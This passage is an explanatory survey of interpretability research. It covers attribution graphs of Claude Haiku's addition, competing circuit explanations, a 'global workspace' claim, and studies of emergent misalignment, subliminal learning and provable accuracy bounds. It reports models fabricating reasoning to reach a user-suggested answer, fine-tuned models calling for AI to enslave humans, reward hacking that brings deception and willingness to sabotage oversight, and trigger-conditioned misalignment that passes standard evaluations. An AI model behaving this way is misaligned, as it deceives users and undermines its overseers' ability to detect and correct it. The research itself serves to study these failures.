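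These experiments are a weaker test of the graph than they might seem. The direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how the researchers make the change, so only the later effects test the graph. The researchers also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values or well above their usual strength. Still, "Sacramento" is a very specific result that would be hard to get by disturbing the model at random.

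Broader tests on the 18-layer model gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, a feature's influence on another feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. But when the researchers disturbed the original model and the copy in the same way, their responses were similar one layer later and increasingly different in the layers after that.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

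Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Haiku answered every sum correctly. Because the recordings covered every possible input for this task, the researchers could describe a feature's activity on it completely, without guessing the feature's meaning from examples.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. (The graph also has a path of intermediate precision.) Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within 5 of the right answer is enough to identify it. The one closest to 92 is 95.

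The feature for the combination of 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Haiku needs a step like this because a feature can't detect a sum directly. A feature adds a contribution from each number and activates if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature activates for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5. Together, the four contributions exceed twice the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of these sums must also activate the feature, although they equal 4 and 6.

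Changing the features mostly had the expected effects:

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Haiku answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |

In the first two rows, the tens digit stays the same and the last digit changes, as expected if separate paths produce the two digits. The 98 looks as though the model had added 9 and 9, but the same explanation would predict 92 in the second row, where Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

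When they asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how it computed the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The description is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but the graph shows an estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data and learns to add by a different process, so its explanation needn't match its computation. A carrying step could still be hidden in the graph's error terms, but the interventions show that the paths in the graph affect the answer.

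Other explanations by the model were more misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to calculate a cosine and multiply it by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku changed its written working to reach them.

The addition features also work outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than more sums would be, because the citation contains no explicit addition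 problem.

Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics" by studying neurons directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers partly by their position on circles, and argued that the models add by rotation, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues consider these accounts largely compatible with theirs, although some of their features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves. They also acknowledge that some of their less important features may be artefacts of how the transcoder divides up a circle.

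### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues subjectively estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they describe as existence proofs. These show that a mechanism operates in one case, but not how common it is. For instance, Haiku seemed to plan the rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

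The fixed attention patterns cause some of the failures. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should use induction heads to output "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output, but not how the model selected that earlier word to attend to. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed Haiku copying the letter of the right option, but not how it determined that 1945 was the right year.

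Error nodes can also hide the computation. The researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. A transcoder learns from ordinary text and is likely to do worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones a safety check most needs to cover.

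The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why these features were inactive, but the graph won't include them unless the researcher already suspects they matter.

Simplifying the graph can introduce errors. In one of the research model's graphs, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over many layers when each layer had its own transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a single step. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the original model contains the longer chain.

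Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise addition features in their 18-layer model, so the parallel paths aren't unique to Haiku.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Even a graph without errors might not be the only good explanation, a problem researchers call non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate. In all cases, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed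 causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

A small hypothetical network shows how this can happen. It should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. One pair of neurons detects "A or B" and "A and B", and the network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. Another pair detects "A without B" and "B without A", and the network adds both of their outputs to the result. It outputs 1 if the total is above ½.

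| A | B | First pair | Second pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair alone gives the right output for every input. A researcher who found the first pair and deleted everything else would see no errors and might conclude that this pair was the mechanism. Another researcher could conclude the same about the second pair. Deleting one pair from the full network changes no outputs, so that test would suggest that neither pair matters.

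Additional measurements show that the network uses both pairs. Deleting both destroys the behaviour, and the total, unlike the output, falls from 2 to 1 when either is deleted. Other ambiguities are harder to remove. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 computes "or" if 1 means true, but "and" if 1 means false. The way the rest of the network uses the neuron's output can, at best, favour one reading.

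Méloux and colleagues could list every explanation only because their networks were tiny. Their result means that reproducing Haiku's behaviour isn't enough to confirm the account of how it adds numbers. Nobody can do the same for Haiku, though, so the result doesn't show that the account is wrong.

### Choosing between explanations

Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty for decades. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on their experience to propose rules for inferring mechanisms from observations. Under these rules, researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and check how far a result depends on the method of measurement. They should also separate four kinds of claim that are easy to confuse: claims about whether a model contains some information, whether it uses that information, what operation a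 component performs on it, and how the components depend on one another.

An experiment on mice illustrates the last of these. Before a mouse makes a delayed movement, an area in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the delay ended. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they might have concluded that it hardly mattered, as with the pairs of neurons above. Similarly, when researchers delete an attention head from a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

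The account of Haiku's addition meets these standards fairly well. The interventions show that the model uses the features, and the separate effects on the tens and last digits support the roles the researchers assigned to them. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics without a transcoder, which makes it less likely that the transcoder created them. The exact division into features is less certain. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random weights find different individual features but reproducible groups of directions. If the same were true of transcoders, a retrained transcoder might find different features but still show an approximate path and a last-digit path.

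For a stronger test, researchers would state the rival accounts in advance and choose an intervention for which those accounts predict different answers. Hu and colleagues recommend this, but their rules don't specify how much evidence is enough, and following all the rules wouldn't rule out every other explanation. Hu and colleagues also expect researchers to revise the unit of explanation as results come in.

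### A global workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers moved from studying single prompts to making a general claim about how a language model organises its computations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, compares Claude with the human brain as one theory describes it. According to this theory, people can report and reason with only a small part of what their brains process, while the rest runs automatically. This small part, which is available for many purposes, is called the global workspace.

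Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later. A Jacobian lists how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens averages this effect over many contexts (Bownds, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). A pattern of activity therefore gets the same reading wherever it occurs, whereas the weights in an attribution graph apply only to one prompt. But averaging can hide a representation whose effect depends on context. If it makes a word more likely in half of the contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero.

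The researchers call the representations that the lens finds the "J-space" and located them in a band of intermediate layers. They tested whether the model can report what the J-space contains, call up a concept and hold it there, and use its contents for unspoken steps in reasoning. They also tested whether many different tasks can draw on the same contents, and whether routine processing carries on without the J-space. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

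In the most informative test, blocking the J-space left Claude able to converse normally but without its "higher-order cognitive functions", according to Anthropic. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts don't depend on the J-space. J-space patterns are smaller than other representations, so the damage probably didn't come just from removing a lot of activity.

The lens searches for representations that lead to words, so it will tend to find ones the model can report. The first property is therefore partly built into the method. The lens doesn't guarantee that the same representations will carry intermediate steps or serve many tasks, so those results are better evidence for a workspace.

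Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, examined the claim in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the Anthropic researchers while the work was in progress, and their questions led to some of the later findings. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which includes a small reproduction on an open model, cautions that the results don't show that Claude has or lacks subjective experiences.

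Tests on a finished model can't establish why training would produce a workspace. One possible reason is efficiency. If 1,000 concepts each needed a separate connection to 100 tasks, the model would have to learn 100,000 connections. With a shared format that every concept could enter and every task could use, it would need only 1,100. That would fit the idea that training favours compressible solutions, but the same efficiency could produce several smaller workspaces, or one whose contents the model couldn't put into words. Researchers could test the explanation by applying the lens to copies saved throughout training, as others did with induction heads, and checking whether the J-space forms when the model starts to use the same concepts for many tasks. They could also vary how many tasks share concepts in the training data and see whether this affects if or when a workspace forms.

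## Emergent misalignment, a generalisation that theory did not predict

Fine-tuning usually changes how a model does one task and little else. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which it changed much more. In work first released in February 2025, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning.

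The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected. But it also sometimes answered harmless questions on other subjects by saying that AI should enslave humans, giving illegal advice or praising Nazi ideology. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They used another language model to judge answers to eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. It rated 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, and none of the original GPT-4o's. With the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

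The 20% figure probably overstates how common such answers were, because the researchers had picked the eight questions for the interesting behaviour they brought out. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code wasn't itself the cause. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching, so the code's content alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply, since giving someone insecure code without a warning looks malicious unless they asked for it. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not show the same broad misalignment.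 The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.

Betley and colleagues write that the finding surprised even researchers in the field, though they report no forecasts made beforehand. Biderman and colleagues observe that such forecasts are uncommon, except for forecasts of the loss. A scaling law for the loss on insecure code would not have predicted how the model answers someone who is bored.

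### Two lessons that fit the same data

The fine-tuning loss covers only answers to coding requests. A model could reduce it by learning to write insecure code or by learning to behave maliciously in general, and both fit the examples equally well. Which one it learns depends on inductive bias, as it did for the digit classifier that could use either the strokes or the grey square.

A toy model with two adjustable weights shows how the broad lesson could win. Suppose that

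harm on coding requests = kg + c

harm on other questions = kg

The weight g affects every answer, and c affects only code. Both start at zero, and k measures how strongly the model's behaviour responds to a change in g. Training pushes harm on code, kg + c, towards 1 but does not constrain harm on other questions, kg. Gradient descent changes g at k times the rate of c, so harm on other questions ends up at k²/(k² + 1). Half of the harm carries over to other questions when k is 1, and 90% does when k is 3. The narrow solution, with g = 0 and c = 1, fits the training data equally well, but when k is 3 it requires a change in the weights about three times as large as the one gradient descent makes.

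Real fine-tuning involves billions of weights, but the evidence that it is nearly lazy makes a linear picture more plausible than it would be for training from scratch. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in language models and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how much a solution lowers the loss for a given size of weight change, and stability is how well it withstands small disturbances to the weights. In the toy model, a large k makes the general solution more efficient.

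Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to see whether any would lead to a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other questions at the same or lower training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they sampled more answers. This is consistent with the idea that the broad solution is easier to find, but they tested only one model and one dataset.

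Efficiency and stability describe the preference but don't explain where it comes from. In terms of the toy model, it is still unclear why k should be large, or why a language model should contain anything like a single control for malice.

### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a control. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and measured which features became more active on 44 questions. To test whether each of the 1,000 features that increased most could make the original model give misaligned answers, they steered the model by adding that feature's direction to its activations.

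This left ten features with strong effects. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, activates in pretraining text on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. Several of the others activate on sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

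Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because that makes the training answers more probable. The same character would also answer other questions differently, so the model's answers change on topics that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

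Their experiments with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, support this account. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers in one subject, and it became broadly misaligned. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so it is unlikely to have taught the model a malicious character from nothing. Some of the model's written reasoning even mentioned a "bad boy" persona. (As Haiku's account of its own addition showed, a model's description of its reasoning isn't reliable evidence by itself.)

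This account places part of the explanation in the pretraining data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. It is therefore plausible that the features come from fiction. To show that such stories are necessary, someone would have to pretrain models with and without them and fine-tune both on the same insecure code.

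An alternative explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and exposes behaviour that the training had suppressed. The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) refers to this idea, and Schreiber and Goldstein also favour it because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. They acknowledge that those models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in a model that had only been pretrained before fine-tuning. However, that model answered every question with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, where it is harder to tell misalignment from insecure code.

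### One direction or several

The change to the weights can be very small. Researchers often fine-tune with an adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to some of them. The simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, adds to a layer's output the vector

b (a · x)

where x is the layer's input and a and b are learned lists of numbers. The adapter always adds the same direction b, in an amount that depends on how well the input matches a. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, a and b contain 10,000 numbers, compared with 25 million weights in the layer. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that one such adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

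So the model doesn't need separate training for each kind of bad behaviour. The broad effect also occurs with adapters much larger than rank 1, so it can't be caused only by a rank-1 adapter being too simple to learn something narrow.

Turner and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter changed direction abruptly during training, which looked like an internal sign of the model becoming misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, but over repeated cycles of harmful and harmless training they found no consistent match between such changes and the model's behaviour.

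They also found a flaw in their own evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse. About 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to repair the model and even protect it against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o. Their result may well hold, but it would be stronger with a similar check for superficial differences between the datasets.

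Soligo and colleagues extended the idea of a single control by comparing models fine-tuned on different datasets. For each model, they subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones, and called the result a misalignment direction. These directions were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this similarity depends on the choice of datasets. The datasets compared earlier all consisted of people asking for advice. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing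 only the insecure-code direction raised it from 4.5% to 15.3%. In Olmo, at least, the medical and insecure-code datasets did not produce the same internal change.

Li and colleagues also argue against describing the effect as an evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmful answers were concentrated on prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data. The instructed models showed no such pattern on average, but they varied widely. The correlation between harm and distance from the data was −0.66 in one instructed model and +0.69 in another.

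Their evidence is compatible with a persona feature that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data, but it counts against the idea that the model adopts a character equally in every conversation. Betley and colleagues had already found that asking for answers in the form of code made the insecure-code models more misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets strengthened different mixtures of their ten features, with insecure code again the most unusual. "Toxic persona" is therefore a reasonable name for one component of the mechanism, but it does not describe well what every fine-tuned model has learned.

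### Reward hacking and hidden signals

The insecure code was an artificial dataset, but a similar change can begin without anyone writing harmful examples. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), two groups reported in 2025 that reward hacking also leads to broader misalignment. Taylor and colleagues found this with harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found it with the kind of reinforcement learning companies use to produce their models.

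OpenAI found a milder effect when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active. An evaluation that tested only for openly malicious answers would have missed these changes.

Even data with no visible connection to harm can pass misalignment from one model to another. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o generate number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers without the instruction. The fine-tuned model became misaligned, most clearly on questions formatted like the training data, possibly because the sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes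 a stricter experiment, in which a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code generated the numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, and training on the rest could still cause misalignment.

Cloud and colleagues, who named this effect subliminal learning in 2025, proved a theorem that explains part of it. Suppose that the teacher and the student start from the same weights θ₀, and that the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount Δ. For an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) lists how steeply each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to imitate the teacher, its weights move by

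s = η Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the inputs. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

s · Δ = η Σ ‖J(x)Δ‖²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If Δ came from a small gradient step on some loss, imitating the teacher will also lower that loss for the student, or leave it unchanged to a first approximation. Copying a teacher's numbers can therefore make the student's other behaviour more like the teacher's.

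The argument needs the two models to share their starting weights, because otherwise the difference between their outputs is no longer J(x)Δ and the squares no longer appear. It also covers only one small step and assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, whereas the student in the experiment was trained on sampled numbers that had passed a filter. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. The overlap could be too small to matter, so the theorem doesn't predict how misaligned a student will become, or how many numbers it would have to train on to get there.

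Subliminal learning complicates the evidence for personas, because language models wrote most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on an internet forum. The lowest-rated answers made models broadly misaligned, so emergent misalignment doesn't require a teacher model. Models also became somewhat misaligned when fine-tuned on the highest-rated answers, which suggests that some of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.

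### Predicting it before training

By 2026, researchers were trying to predict which models would become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, running each fine-tuning twice with different random seeds, and compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse after insecure code in both runs, while three other models were worse in only one. The original finding also held up in GPT-4o. With that model included, the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with model size and was consistent only in models with more than about 200 billion parameters.

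Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. A shift of 0.5 in the table means the rate of bad behaviour rose halfway from its original value to 100%, averaged over datasets and behaviours.

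| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. These eight models are all below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from insecure code. Insecure code also produced almost no misaligned answers in them on the original eight questions, and most of the larger shifts came from other datasets. So a model that shows little effect from one dataset may still be affected by another.

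The ranking is provisional, because Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's study a second run changed the conclusion for three of the twelve models. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may be due to its unusual architecture, because the adapters did not modify a large part of most of its layers.

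Li and colleagues had more success predicting which prompts would bring out the misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they averaged a model's activations on the training prompts. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73. The original models' answers showed almost no such pattern.

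This is a real forecast, since the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. But the figure overstates its precision, because Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that worked best. The correlation was also strong at many other layers. In a similar test on individual prompts, Zhang and colleagues used earlier activations to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

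Adding a few random tokens to a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and the change in distance didn't predict this either. Li and colleagues found a direction in the activations that predicted it better, but they had to fit that direction to answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to make predictions before fine-tuning.

The form of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, training on the functions made the model less misaligned on ordinary questions than training on the original advice did. Across the datasets they converted, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. An explanation based on the data's similarity to the test questions would have predicted this, but one based only on how malicious the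 content is would not.

Theory says something about timing, for a related problem. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse why fine-tuning on harmless material, such as maths problems, can weaken a model's safety training. They assume that safety depends on a few directions in the space of weights, and that the fine-tuning gradient at first points almost entirely away from them. If the loss is curved in a way that bends the path towards those directions, the weights accelerate into them, and the distance they move grows as t², where t is training time. The damage grows as the square of that distance, so early in training

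loss of safety ∝ t⁴

Doubling the training time would then cause 16 times as much damage. This is a definite prediction, but its constants depend on curvatures that must be measured in each model. It also doesn't cover what a model will do once its safety training has weakened. Harmful data may push the weights towards the sensitive directions from the start.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment tended to appear after the model had learned most of the task. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers had become significantly worse. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping early could have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

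A model that passes such a test may still have changed. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once the share of bad data reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

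*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with three other remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and adding requests for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. All three could make a model look aligned on standard questions, but with the right trigger in the prompt, the model was as broadly misaligned as one that had received no remedy. The researchers found that such triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance.

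## Proving what a trained network does

Random testing is unlikely to find a trigger that rarely appears, or any other rare failure. If a model fails on a fraction p of its inputs, the probability of seeing no failure in N random tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. After N tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 10,000 tests, this limit is 0.03%, so the model could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

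Like any test score, this limit holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and users who search for ways around a model's safety training break that condition. Training doesn't reliably remove rare failures either, because it minimises the average loss, to which a very rare failure adds almost nothing. Yet when a model is used at large scale, such failures can become certain to happen eventually, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

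A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Most earlier proofs about neural networks concerned slight changes to a single input, showing, for example, that no small alteration to a photograph changes the label the network gives it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) set out to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, using an explanation of its mechanism to shorten the proof.

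### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no layers of neurons and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers.

A proof in this work consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Running the network on every list gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. A program that always outputs 0% takes no operations, but its result gives no information about the network.

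The attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number rises by 1, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the list 5, 20, 22, 23, about 76% of the attention goes to 23, 22% to 22 and 2% to 20. Even for the list 22, 22, 22, 23, the largest number gets 53% of the attention.

Because the head outputs a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the network must be right on the list 10, 20, 30, 25 if it is right on every list that ends in 25 and otherwise contains only 10, 25 and 30, with at least one 30, and on every such list with 20 in place of 10. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the lists are. The explanation also showed that the order of the numbers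 hardly matters, so the researchers could assume the least favourable order without weakening the proof much.

Even shorter proofs replace exact values with worst cases. Suppose the margin between the right answer and a wrong one is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 when the largest number is 40, and 0 and 10 when it is 50. The margin is 10 in both cases, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. If the proof first moves the average of the second part, for each largest number, into the first part, the parts become 10 and 0 in both cases, and the worst values add up to 10. The table shows the effect of this correction, along with the results of other proofs.

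| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use worst cases, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use worst cases, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use worst cases, with cheaper error estimates for two components | 2 million | 28.3% |

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. The 95.3% bound allows for errors on nearly 800,000 lists, while the networks got about 13,000 wrong. Testing the networks on 10,000 random lists would have measured their accuracy much more closely, with only a small chance of error.

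The amount of computation saved grows with the length of the list. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every possible list would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The method that checks at most three different numbers took under two minutes to prove an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy is about 99.5%.

Gross and colleagues also used the bounds to grade explanations. They measured understanding by counting the values a proof still has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. A proof that runs the network on every list has about a billion such values, and one that checks lists of at most three different numbers has about 16,000. According to the explanation, the network's attention depends on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention depended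 less on anything else. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, regardless of how researchers found it.

Such a grade can distinguish between rival accounts. Wu and colleagues proposed a unified account of how networks combine shuffles, then built proofs from it and from an earlier account based on smaller groups. In an example from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), the proof from their account guarantees that a network is 100% accurate, while the proof from the earlier account guarantees only that it is at least 0% accurate. Their proofs gave informative bounds for most of the networks they trained, but not all.

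### Small errors that add up

A proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Together they typically amount to about 0.3, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 10.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. A simple pattern described the attention scores with only a small error. But the scores are a product of several matrices, and when the team simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this but makes the proof longer. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

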